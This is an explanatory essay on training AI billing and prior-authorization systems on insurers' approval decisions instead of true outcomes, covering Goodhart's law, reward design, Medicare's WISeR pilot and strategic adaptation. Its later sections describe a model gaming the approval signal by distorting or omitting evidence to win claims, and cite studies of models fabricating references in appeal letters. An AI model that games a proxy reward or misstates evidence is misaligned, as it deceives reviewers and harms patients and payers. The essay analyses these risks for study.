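# Training AI on an adversarial gatekeeper's approvals instead of true outcomes

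## How an AI comes to be trained on approvals

A gatekeeper is an institution that decides from paperwork whether someone gets money, care or permission, as a health insurer does when it rules on a hospital's bill. An applicant system is an AI system that prepares what the gatekeeper judges, such as a claim, a set of billing codes or an appeal letter. To improve an applicant system, developers need a way to measure the quality of its work. The gatekeeper's past decisions are the obvious candidate because they are plentiful, already on file and directly tied to revenue. A decision that developers use as training data or as a score is an approval signal.

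Acceptance is only a stand-in for whether care makes patients better, though, because an insurer can pay for care that a patient didn't need or refuse care that a patient did. American health insurance is the main case for studying that gap, because hospitals and insurers have spent decades responding to each other's payment rules, and both now use AI. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large insurers in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization (the insurer's approval that some treatments require in advance) and 44% for judging claims.

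### Policy, reward and two kinds of training

A policy is whatever determines a system's output for a given input. For a language model, the policy is the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text. A reward is a number that scores an output. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of health-care applications, describes the reward as defining which events are good and bad for the system.

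In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a large amount of general text and train it further on pairs of inputs and example answers. This makes the example answers more probable, so the model learns to imitate them, including any faults they share.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers. The model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore learn to give answers that no person ever wrote, so its behavior depends heavily on what the reward function scores highly.

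### One case, from note to appeal

Nathan Wan, head of AI at the billing company Ensemble Health Partners, described the parties in health care in his AI Engineer conference talk *AI That Pays* (2025). Patients receive care, providers (hospitals, doctors and nurses) deliver it, and payers, which include private insurers and the government programs Medicare and Medicaid, fund it.

Suppose a 74-year-old woman comes to hospital with pneumonia. The doctors treat her without the prior authorization that a planned operation might have required, and they write notes. After she goes home, a trained coder reads the notes and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose current American version has more than 70,000 codes.

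Pneumonia has its own code. If the notes also mention fast breathing and a need for oxygen, reasonable doctors might disagree about whether the patient had acute respiratory failure. The diagnosis affects payment because software uses the codes to sort the stay into a diagnosis-related group (DRG), and Medicare pays hospitals for most inpatient stays largely by group, at a rate fixed in advance. Pneumonia with acute respiratory failure falls into a better-paid group than pneumonia alone.

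The hospital then sends the payer a claim listing the patient's details, the codes and the charges. The payer may pay only part of the claim. *Pattern Intelligence* (Lodhiya and McManus, 2026) describes software that looks for patterns in denied and underpaid claims at six hospital systems. It includes a sample claim for a knee operation and related services, for which the contract implied a payment of $2,480 and the payer sent $2,168 with standard reason codes. In the pneumonia case, the payer might accept the pneumonia, reject the respiratory failure and pay the lower rate.

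The hospital can appeal. Its staff gather the patient's record, the clinical guidelines and the payer's own policy, and argue that the evidence meets the criteria. Some authorization disputes also go to a peer-to-peer call between a doctor for the provider and one for the payer. In the AI Engineer talk, Wan described a claim that went through four denials and four appeals, with the money arriving 200 days after the procedure.

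### Approved, warranted and good for the patient

The pneumonia case raises three separate questions: whether the payer approved the claim, whether the claim was warranted, meaning that the facts and the applicable rules justified it, and whether the patient got better. People who work with billing data easily confuse these, partly because only the payer's decision is recorded in a neat column.

Payers approve some claims that are not warranted. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin et al., 2025) cites a federal inspector's estimate that $6.7 billion of Medicare's 2010 payments to doctors for visits and consultations, 21% of the total, went to claims with wrong codes or inadequate documentation. Payers also refuse some claims that are warranted. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, insurers partly or fully reversed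 nearly 82% of the prior authorization denials that were appealed in 2023, according to figures cited by Mello and colleagues. Only a small share of denials are appealed, presumably the more promising ones, and a reversal is itself another decision by the gatekeeper, so the percentage doesn't show how often denials are wrong.

Whether a claim is warranted is also separate from whether the patient gets better. Nassar and colleagues point out that a slightly wrong visit code does not change the care, because the code exists for billing. A correct code does not help the patient either, and a treatment can satisfy every coverage rule and still fail.

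Warrant is still hard to measure. Nassar and colleagues, who built a coding tool at Oracle Health, asked an in-house expert to check 117 visits that a professional coder had already coded. The expert disagreed with the coder on 65 of them, or 56%. This was one expert and a small sample, but it is a reason not to assume that a reliable set of "true" codes exists apart from the payer's decisions. Mistakes can also leave the hospital underpaid. The same paper cites an estimate that doctors in Florida billed nearly 9% of primary care visits at too low a level, so a tool that raises codes may be correcting errors.

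Suppose a hospital sends a payer 1,000 requests, of which 700 are warranted and 300 are not. The payer decides most of them correctly.

| Invented example | Payer approves | Payer denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted | 560 | 140 (wrongful denials) | 700 |
| Not warranted | 60 (accepted errors) | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The approval rate is 62%. The hospital's payment records contain only the bottom row of the table, so they don't show the 60 accepted errors or the 140 wrongful denials. The accepted-error share, q, is 60 of the 620 approvals, or about 9.7%. Denials are a much less reliable guide to whether a request was warranted, since 140 of the 380 (37%) are mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with a fallible checker, uses matching notation, with p for the acceptance rate (0.62 here) and q for the share of accepted answers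 that are hacks. The fraction of requests both approved and warranted is p(1 − q), or 0.56. Training can change all of these numbers. The table doesn't measure patients' health, and some of the 700 warranted requests will not help the patient.

### Predicting the payer's decision

Approvals can become part of an applicant system's training in several ways, and some have much more public evidence than others. The best documented is the use of a model that predicts what the payer will do.

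In *Deep Claim*, Kim, Sridharan and colleagues (2020) matched 2,905,026 claims from two American health systems with the payers' responses. They counted a claim as denied if the response carried any of a list of denial codes. They then trained a neural network on this data to predict the chance of denial, the likely reasons and the date of the first response. At one of the two health systems, with the threshold set so that 95% of flagged claims were denials, the network caught 22% more denials than the best rival method.

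After predicting whether a claim will be denied, the software calculates how sensitive the prediction is to each field and flags the most sensitive ones so that staff can "review and modify" them. This is useful if the field is a missing subscriber number. But the calculation works the same way on a diagnosis code, and it includes no information about whether the patient has the disease. Kim and colleagues wrote that a commercial product would need a way to prevent fraudulent use.

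Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, apply a narrower version of the idea in a system built around a language model. A predictor trained on 79,263 synthetic claims scores a claim, then scores it again after a hypothetical change. The changes are obtaining prior authorization and bringing the processing time to a typical level. Neither alters the description of the patient, and this restriction is a large part of what keeps the tool from suggesting false descriptions to win approval.

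Hospitals use such predictors. The American Hospital Association's *3 Ways AI Can Improve Revenue-Cycle Management* (2024) describes a health-care network in Fresno, California, that uses a tool to check claims before submission and flag likely denials, based on the network's payment history and the payers' rules. According to Wan's AI Engineer talk, staff at Ensemble link old authorization requests to the denials that followed, so that software can point out problems in a new request, such as a missing procedure. Wan also said that most denials come from technical errors, such as faulty registration or missing data, rather than medical disagreement. If that is right, much of what a hospital learns from a predictor is how to fill in forms properly, which is hard to object to.

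A predictor fitted to all 1,000 decisions in the invented example would treat the 140 wrongful denials as examples of bad requests. Mello and colleagues criticize tools trained on insurers' past decisions for treating historical denials as "true" signals of appropriateness. A predictor starts to act as a reward when a person or a program keeps editing a claim until the predicted risk falls.

### Imitating past claims

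The simplest method would be to fine-tune a model only on claims that a payer has paid. In the invented example, the training set would contain 620 claims, 60 of which would teach the model how to get an unwarranted claim paid. No public document shows a developer doing exactly this.

Developers' statements come fairly close to describing training on approvals. Ensemble (2026) announced in March that it was building a language model for hospital billing with the AI company Cohere. The partners would fine-tune it on real billing tasks and draw on "payer trends and denial behaviors", along with synthetic data. Ensemble planned to release the model in the second half of the year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Ensemble partners with Cohere to build first RCM-native large language model*. For another product with Cohere, a platform of AI agents, Ensemble cited training on more than a decade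 of its "performance data". The company has not specified whether the training examples are paid claims, all claims or something else, which is the detail that matters here.

In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (June 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues trained two small language models to read a hospital discharge summary and list the ICD codes. They used MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, databases of patient records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They started with supervised fine-tuning on summaries paired with the codes on file, then used reinforcement learning. For each summary, the model wrote a group of answers, and training favored those that scored above the group's average.

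The score was F1, which balances two fractions. Precision, P, is the share of the model's codes that are on file. Recall, R, is the share of the codes on file that the model found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the file holds four codes and the model lists five, three of which match, P is 3/5, R is 3/4 and the reward is 2/3.

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. On MIMIC-III, restricted to the 50 most common codes, the larger model's F1 score, pooled over all test cases, was 18.2 out of 100 with the best prompt, 72.6 after fine-tuning and 73.6 after reinforcement learning. With the full set of codes, it scored 5.7, 45.8 and 56.5, while an older specialist classifier scored 59.7.

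The codes on file, which Wang and colleagues call the gold set, are the hospital's billing codes. For MIMIC-IV, MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* page describes the table as a record of "all diagnoses a patient was billed for", which trained staff determine from signed notes. For MIMIC-III, according to MIMIC's *diagnoses icd* page, the codes were created "for billing purposes at the end of the hospital stay". Their order also follows billing convention, so in a sepsis case the infectious agent has to come first and sepsis second.

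This reward measures how well the model reproduces one hospital's billing codes, which is not quite the same as a payer's approval. The MIMIC-IV table has five columns, none of them for the payer's decision, so a code that the payer later refused counts as much as one it paid for. The reward does not favor expensive codes either, since a model that adds a lucrative diagnosis missing from the bill loses precision. The hospital's staff presumably knew the payment rules when they coded, and if they recorded too much severity or too little, the model is rewarded for doing the same. In one later stage of the training, prompts list codes that the model had missed and describe them as confirmed applicable, when the only confirmation is that the hospital billed for them.

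### Reinforcement learning on paid or denied

A developer could go further and give the model one point when the payer pays and none when it refuses. In the invented example, the model would earn 620 points, 60 of them for errors the payer accepted. No public document shows anyone training a billing or authorization system this way.

The nearest hint comes from Plushcap's *Ensemble and Cohere building the first RCM‑native healthcare LLM*, a summary of a post by Cohere. It lists reinforcement learning among the methods used to build the billing model but does not specify the reward. The reward could be payment, but it could just as well be an expert's rating or agreement with a written procedure.

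Published research uses other rewards. In *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026) trained a program to select passages of Medicare coverage policy and decide when it had read enough. Its reward was +1 if those passages led a rule-based checker to the same decision as the complete set of policies and −1 otherwise, minus a small penalty for each passage. The requests were synthetic. In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which AI agents handle authorization requests on both the provider's and the payer's side. Fixed checks and a language model judge determine the score, and no real insurer is involved.

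An AI can be trained on logs of payers' past decisions instead of by trial and error on live claims. Live training would be slow, since payers can take 200 days to answer, and hospitals would probably not let an untrained system experiment on real claims. Sharifullin and colleagues trained entirely on logged episodes because experimenting in health care is unsafe, and billing companies have their own logs of real decisions. The absence of public examples is therefore weak evidence that nobody is training AI this way.

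### Keeping whichever version earns most

Approvals can also shape a system without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation built a tool that reads a patient's chart, checks it against an insurer's criteria for a drug and drafts the authorization request. To test it, the team assembled past cases, including approvals and denials, into what it called "ground truth" files. When the language model's output differed from these files, staff reviewed the case, refined the prompt or added source data, and tested again. The model eventually got the authorization status right in all 83 cases, but staff had tuned the tool on those same cases, so the score somewhat overstates its accuracy. The version for Ocrevus, a multiple sclerosis drug, went live in January 2026.

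Duke's staff were matching past decisions and the evidence behind them, whereas Ensemble's measure is closer to revenue. In the AI Engineer talk, Wan said the company judges its AI-drafted appeal letters by the overturn rate, which is how often the payer reverses a denial, and that a clinician approves each letter before it goes out. No public document describes a company choosing between versions purely on what they earn. But a team that tracks overturn rates and drops the prompts that do badly is doing much of what reinforcement learning does, slowly and by hand. If one prompt gets 620 approvals in a thousand and another gets 660, a manager cannot tell from the totals whether the extra 40 are requests the payer used to refuse wrongly or unwarranted ones it used to stop.

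## What makes a gatekeeper adversarial

A gatekeeper is adversarial when its interests partly conflict with the applicant's, its errors tend to serve those interests, and it changes its rules in response to what applicants do. It doesn't have to be malicious, and most of its decisions can be right.

A simple count of errors is a poor test of the second condition because it ignores how many requests of each kind the payer received. In the invented example of 1,000 requests, the payer wrongly denied 140 of 700 warranted requests and wrongly approved 60 of 300 unwarranted ones, so it erred 20% of the time on each kind. A payer leans toward refusing if it refuses more than a reviewer with the same paperwork and no money at stake would. If that reviewer would also err 20% of the time on each kind, a payer that denied 210 warranted requests and approved only 30 unwarranted ones would be leaning,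 and both the extra denials and the fewer approvals would save it money.

Other imperfect judges of an AI's work fail to meet at least one of the three conditions. A noisy but neutral checker, such as a grading program with a few bugs, gains nothing from its mistakes and doesn't change when an AI exploits them. Human raters can fall for flattery or a confident tone, so their errors lean toward approval, and they lose nothing by approving, whereas an insurer loses money. A fair judge may well tighten a rule after watching lawyers abuse it, which meets the third condition, but keeps none of the money in dispute.

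### Goodhart's law with an opponent

Goodhart's law, as usually summarized, is that a measure fails once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this failure as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimization. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen, and a developer who uses approvals as a proxy for warranted requests is exposed to all four.

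In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure is the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest score also favors lucky noise. A developer who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the most approvals will tend to keep one whose requests happened to reach lenient reviewers. In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Payers' accuracy on past requests, which people wrote, is a poor guide to their accuracy on requests that a model has written to maximize approval.

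The causal variant arises when someone intervenes on the measure. Suppose careful doctors fill in forms completely and choose treatments well. Complete forms will then correlate with warranted requests, but software that completes the forms doesn't improve the doctors' choice of treatment.

The adversarial variant adds another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two groups of cases. In one, "cobra effects", a regulator pays for a measure and people produce what is measured instead of what the regulator wants. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A payer takes the same risk when it pays hospitals more for patients recorded as more severely ill.

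In "adversarial misalignment", nobody pays the other party to raise the measure. It simply knows which measure the regulator will select on, and acts first. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model the regulator's measure is

M_R = G_R + X,

where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is something irrelevant to it. The other party selects on M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is its own goal. If X averages zero, M_A is uncorrelated with G_A over all cases. Among the cases the regulator selects, though, X tends to be high, so the correlation becomes positive and the regulator's selection ends up serving the other party.

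The same danger arises in insurance, though the model needs some adjusting to fit. The developer is the regulator, and X is how little a request costs the payer. If the payer approves cheap requests more readily, then approvals reflect both whether care is warranted and how cheap it is. A system trained on them learns to request cheaper care, whether or not it is the care the facts justify. The payer distorts the developer's measure, the approval, just as hospitals can distort the payer's measure, the code on the claim.

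Experiments on reward hacking mostly omit this second distortion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses adversarial Goodhart, but uses the term for a trained model manipulating its proxy. The paper's models were too weak to do that, and it warns that its results may not hold for stronger ones. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. That seems right for insurance, where the word covers both a hospital that pads its billing codes and a payer that refuses valid claims.

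### Who gains from a denial

A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a largely fixed payment for each member, so it can keep what it doesn't spend on care. Its interests conflict with its members' only partly, because an untreated illness can lead to a larger bill later, members can leave a plan that refuses too much, and paying for useless care benefits only the seller.

The conflict is more explicit in the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. This pilot program began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It brought prior authorization for services such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators into traditional Medicare, the government-run version, which had rarely required it. Private technology companies review the requests, and the government encourages them to use AI. A doctor can skip the request,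 but then a company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set out the companies' pay in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). A company earns a percentage of the spending that its denials avert. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the elements of the calculation, which amount to

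payment = B × (1 − d) × r × k.

B is the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, d is a discount for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway, r is the payment rate and k adjusts for the quality of the company's work. With invented values of $1,000 for B, 3% for d, 10% for r and 1 for k, the company earns $97 for a denial and nothing for an approval.

CMS knows this incentive is risky and has added several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review but collects at most one payment for the series. If a later decision or an appeal reverses the denial, the company loses the payment. CMS also audits decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, which WISeR leaves unchanged, and lowers k for companies that make too many mistakes.

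These safeguards reduce the reward for a wrongful denial without removing it. Suppose doctors reverse 40% of wrongful denials. The company keeps $97 on each of the other 60%, an average of about $58 per wrongful denial, before audit penalties and the cost of repeat reviews. The amount left depends on how often CMS audits and how heavily it penalizes errors. Medicare's usual contractors have less to gain from denials, because Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson (2026) notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

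The early record gives some reason for concern. Hanson describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies during the first three months. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when its agreement allowed three. CMS told another that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following program guidance. The letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care, and the companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the program's records. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the group that the records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients.

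### What denials and reversals reveal

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the best national figures on private insurers' decisions. KFF, a health policy research organization, used data that insurers must submit to CMS. The table compares these figures with those for traditional Medicare in fiscal year 2022, the latest year for which KFF gives comparable appeals data for that program.

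| Prior authorization | Medicare Advantage, 2023 | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 49.8 million | 52.8 million | 260,986 |
| Denied | 6.4% | 7.7% | 27.6% |
| Denials appealed | 11.7% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Appeals that succeeded | nearly 82% | 80.7% | 28.7% |

Like the 2023 figure, the 80.7% is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of all denials that were wrong. Out of every 1,000 denials in 2024, doctors or patients appealed 115 and won about 93. Nobody knows how many of the other 885 would have been reversed on appeal. If every denial had been appealed, the share reversed would be 9% if none of those 885 appeals succeeded, 27% if a fifth did, and 98% if all did.

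The 115 cases are probably stronger than average, though some patients with good cases presumably give up because they are ill or don't know they can appeal.

A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied. An upheld denial may also be wrong, since the insurer decides these appeals. To measure wrongful denials properly, independent clinicians would have to judge a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed.

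A high denial rate isn't a reliable sign of bias either. Traditional Medicare denied requests more than three times as often as the private insurers, yet far fewer appeals against its denials succeeded. It required approval for only a short list of services and had chosen several of them because their use had grown suspiciously fast, so we would expect more bad requests.

The insurer Centene denied 12.3% of requests in 2024 and reversed 95.5% of the denials that were appealed. This could be because it refuses first and reconsiders when challenged, or because doctors often leave out supporting documents. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so it has less reason to dispute their requests. It had the fewest requests per member, the smallest share of denials appealed (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51.0%). This is consistent with a smaller conflict of interest leading to fewer disputes,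 but one unusual insurer can't establish that.

A stronger argument for the second condition is that the payer has a reason to correct only one kind of error. It looks for wrongful approvals because they cost it money, but wrongful denials save it money and stand unless someone appeals. If the payer that errs 20% of the time each way later corrects half of its 60 wrongful approvals, 30 remain. If doctors appeal 11.5% of its 140 wrongful denials and win every time, 124 remain. The error rates are then about 18% for warranted requests and 10% for unwarranted ones, although the original reviewers were even-handed.

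### The case for the payer

Payers have good reasons to check claims, as Medicare's experience with ambulance rides illustrates. Kidney patients on dialysis need treatment several times a week, and Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient's condition requires one. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) reports that Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million rides to dialysis between 2003 and 2017, and that many of them did not meet its criteria. Prosecutors had brought dozens of cases against ambulance companies. In 2014 Medicare also began to require documents proving that each patient needed the ride, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Ambulance Taxis*.

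Medicare introduced the requirement in three states first, then in five more and the District of Columbia in 2016, so the economists could compare trends there with trends in the rest of the country. University of Utah's *Regulate before or litigate after* reports a 68% reduction in the states that required approval, a far larger effect than the lawsuits had. Patients' health outcomes didn't change, so Eliason and colleagues concluded that most of the rides had not been medically necessary. KFF puts Medicare's savings at about $650 million over four years.

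This is strong evidence because it includes a comparison group and covers health as well as spending. But it concerns a service with a known fraud problem, where patients could often travel by car instead, so it shows that prior authorization can remove a great deal of waste without hurting patients, not that it usually does.

CMS cites further evidence in its request for applications, some of it weaker. After Medicare began requiring prior approval for a group of hospital procedures that are often cosmetic, such as eyelid surgery, its half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023, though this is a simple before-and-after comparison that spans the pandemic. Members of Medicare Advantage plans, which use prior authorization heavily, receive 9.2% fewer low-value services than people in traditional Medicare, but the two groups differ in other ways.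 A gatekeeper that approves everything can also hurt patients. CMS cites an estimate that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

WISeR has reduced the use of care. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, using electronic records from the two years before the launch and the six months after it. Steroid injections for back pain fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and other targeted services fell about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no decline, which makes it more likely that the prior-authorization requirement caused the drop. Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the study can't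 yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

### How payers change the rules

Medicare decides which services need approval partly in response to what hospitals and suppliers have done. According to KFF, it added medical equipment that suppliers had often provided unnecessarily, then outpatient procedures whose use had jumped, then spinal stimulators and certain neck and back procedures. Payers also loosen rules. Some insurers run "gold card" programs that exempt doctors with a good record, and a Medicare rule from December 2025 allows exemptions for equipment suppliers with approval rates of 90% or more. An applicant system that reached 90% by any means could therefore win its owner an exemption from further checks.

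Insurers change payment rates as well as approval rules. Doctors bill visits at several levels, and more complex visits pay more. In automatic downcoding, the insurer uses software to pay for a lower level than the doctor billed, often without anyone reading the notes. Insurers say they are responding to doctors billing at higher levels more often, and the role of AI tools in that increase is disputed. The doctor can contest the cut by sending the records, but recovering perhaps $40 on one visit may not be worth an hour's work.

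Downcoding is hardest on doctors who code accurately. If software cuts every bill that looks high for its diagnosis, a doctor whose patient really was complicated loses as much as one who exaggerated. The accurate doctor now has a financial reason to exaggerate a little, and if codes rise again, the insurer has a reason to cut further.

### Two rounds of adaptation

Computer scientists call such situations strategic classification. A decision-maker sets a rule, applicants learn roughly what it is, and they change what they submit if the gain is worth the effort. Suppose a payer approves requests that score at least 60 for documentation, and hospitals can easily add 10 points by rewording their notes. A payer that expects this will raise the threshold to 70. It will then reject a warranted request that scores 65 if the hospital hasn't learned to reword its notes.

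Some changes are real improvements, such as finding a test result that someone forgot to attach. The payer's rule may not distinguish these from rewording.

Performative prediction is the more general idea that acting on a prediction can change what it predicts. D(θ) denotes the claims that arrive when the payer uses rule θ. The payer fits a new rule to those claims, hospitals respond, and the payer fits another. The process is stable if θ is the best rule for D(θ), so that refitting changes nothing.

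Downcoding provides a simple invented case. For every $100 of warranted charges, hospitals at first add $10 of padding. The payer cuts every bill by 80% of the average padding, which is $8. Hospitals recover half of the cut with extra padding, so padding rises to $14. The payer cuts $11.20, padding rises to $15.60, and so on. In symbols, padding u and cut c follow

u = 10 + 0.5c, and the next c = 0.8u.

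Each round's change is 0.4 times the previous one, so padding settles at $16.67 and the cut at $13.33. Hospitals that pad then receive $103.34 for $100 of warranted charges, while a hospital that bills accurately receives $86.67. If hospitals answered each dollar cut with more than $1.25 of padding, each change would be larger than the one before, and the amounts would never settle.

The same thing can happen with approvals. The 1,000 requests might all be for back injections, which the payer approves if the notes mention earlier physical therapy. The hospital's system learns this and adds a sentence about therapy wherever it can. In 100 warranted requests, the patient had received therapy but the doctor had forgotten to mention it. In 120 unwarranted ones, the system turns a remark about stretching at home into "a course of conservative treatment".

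The payer sees approvals jump and starts demanding dated records from the therapist. It then approves fewer unwarranted requests, but also fewer requests for patients whose therapist has retired or is slow to reply. In the second round, the hospital's software chases the missing records and recovers approval for 150 warranted requests. The hospital also books a few token therapy sessions for 90 patients who don't need the injection. The payer then demands measurements proving that the therapy failed.

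| Invented example | Warranted and approved | Accepted errors | Wrongful denials | Approval rate | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 560 | 60 | 140 | 62% | 9.7% |
| Hospital adds a sentence | 660 | 180 | 40 | 84% | 21.4% |
| Payer demands records | 490 | 30 | 210 | 52% | 5.8% |
| Hospital supplies records | 640 | 120 | 60 | 76% | 15.8% |
| Payer demands measurements | 450 | 25 | 250 | 47.5% | 5.3% |

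After two rounds, the payer's accepted-error share has nearly halved and wrongful denials have risen from 140 to 250. A hospital without the software does even worse, because it still submits its old paperwork under the new rules. A model trained on the first row's decisions has learned to mention therapy, which no longer helps get approval by the third row. Different numbers could produce a better result, for instance if most of the hospital's changes recovered real records and the payer's new checks were easy to pass.

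WISeR offers some evidence that real applicants adapt. The drop in back injections shrank from about 21% in the program's first three months to about 9% in the next three, while the drop in other targeted services shrank only from 21% to 18%. Doctors "may be adapting rapidly to the new system", said Michael Barnett, a co-author, in Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The rebound could also mean that the companies had cleared their early backlogs. Even if doctors did adapt, the study doesn't distinguish those who learned to document real need from those who learned what to write to get approval.

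### When many applicants use similar models

In the table one hospital adapts to one payer. In practice many hospitals may use similar language models, and then their errors may not cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a paper from September, split each AI agent's action into a part that corrects a gap between the current state and the truth, and a remainder. If N agents' remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

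(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as agents join, but the second doesn't. With ρ at 0.5, even a million agents would leave half of the original variance.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 financial trading scenarios and found that the remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. They then simulated a market with one asset. With accurate information, more AI traders brought the price closer to the asset's true value. When every trader also read commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25–30% less than it appeared, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market with only random traders.

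An appendix maps this framework onto medical billing. The price corresponds to overall billing intensity and the true value to the appropriate level. Hospitals' agents push billing up and payers' agents push it down. If many hospitals' models share a habit, such as associating a certain diagnosis with higher payment, billing could rise everywhere at once. Payers' models trained on those claims would learn to deny more, and hospitals' models would learn from the denials. Ross and colleagues ran no billing experiment and describe the extension to other fields as an open question. Their simulated traders had no opposing side that learned from them, so the experiments did not test the feedback between hospitals and payers that the appendix treats as the main danger.

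## What a system trained for approval can learn to do

If a hospital trains a language model on an insurer's decisions and its approvals go up, the model may have learned to meet the insurer's legitimate requirements for the form of a request, to distort the evidence, to persuade the reviewer without better evidence, to withhold requests that the insurer would probably refuse, or to copy the insurer's own preferences. Only the first is plainly good. A single letter can involve several of these behaviors, and the hospital's payment records look much the same whichever the model learned.

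In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman has a painful knee that sometimes locks, and her doctor wants an MRI scan. The insurer covers the scan only for patients who have had an X-ray and whose knee hasn't improved after six weeks of supervised exercise.

### Meeting requirements of form

Suppose the woman did eight weeks of exercise and had her X-ray at another clinic, but her doctor's note mentions neither. A system trained on past decisions could learn to look for both records, attach them and put the dates where the reviewer expects them. The insurer can then see that the request was warranted all along.

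There is plenty of room for this kind of improvement. Insurers can't look directly into patients' medical records, so they rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) lists incomplete and unclear submissions among the causes of denial that AI could significantly reduce. Ordinary language models seem to need some help writing complete submissions. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) tested three commercial models on several scenarios and found strong clinical content but weak "administrative scaffolding". They didn't train any models, but an insurer will often refuse a clinically excellent letter that lacks the parts its forms require, so training on enough refusals would push a model towards including them.

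A developer could give the model the insurer's checklist instead of training it on the insurer's decisions. Training on decisions also teaches the model requirements that nobody wrote down, and some of those aren't legitimate, such as a reviewer's preference for long letters. A requirement of form is legitimate if it helps the reviewer establish a fact that is relevant under the coverage rule, as a date for each exercise session does.

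### Distorting the evidence

Suppose the woman gave up the exercises after two weeks because they hurt. The system writes that she completed a supervised program, and the insurer approves the scan. Leaving out a fact can distort the evidence just as well, for instance if the letter doesn't mention that the knee had been improving. People were distorting claims in these ways long before language models existed.

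Language models invent evidence even when nobody has trained them on approvals. McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026), in *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-GuidED Procedures*, had four models write appeals against an insurer's denial of a radiology procedure in a simulated case. According to Radiology Business' *Large language models offer potential for helping appeal denied radiology claims*, the models produced 12 letters. Four radiologists scored each letter without knowing which model had written it, for a total of 48 assessments. The researchers then checked the 44 references in the letters. The three offline models had fabricated 80% of theirs, and ChatGPT-4o, the one online model, had fabricated 29%. The radiologists still thought the letters would be useful as templates in 73% of cases.

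The radiologists flagged made-up content in 58% of their assessments of ChatGPT-4o's letters and in 25% of the rest, even though ChatGPT-4o had the smallest share of invented references. It wrote too few letters to support a firm conclusion, and the flags may have concerned content other than the references. The radiologists also agreed with each other no better than chance when they scored the letters. But if a developer had penalized flagged letters in training, the penalty would have favored the models that invented four references out of five. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may well invent less.

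Imitating good letters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Large Language Models to Help Appeal Denied Radiotherapy Services*, Kiser, Waters and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 53 appeal letters by radiation oncologists. They compared it with three off-the-shelf models on 20 simulated patient histories, and three oncologists scored the results blind. The fine-tuned model made up more information than the others and scored worse in every category. This is probably because the doctors' letters contained details from records the model never saw, so it could learn to include such details without learning where to get them. The training letters weren't selected for success, so this wasn't training on approvals, but a developer who fine-tuned a model only on paid claims would run the same risk.

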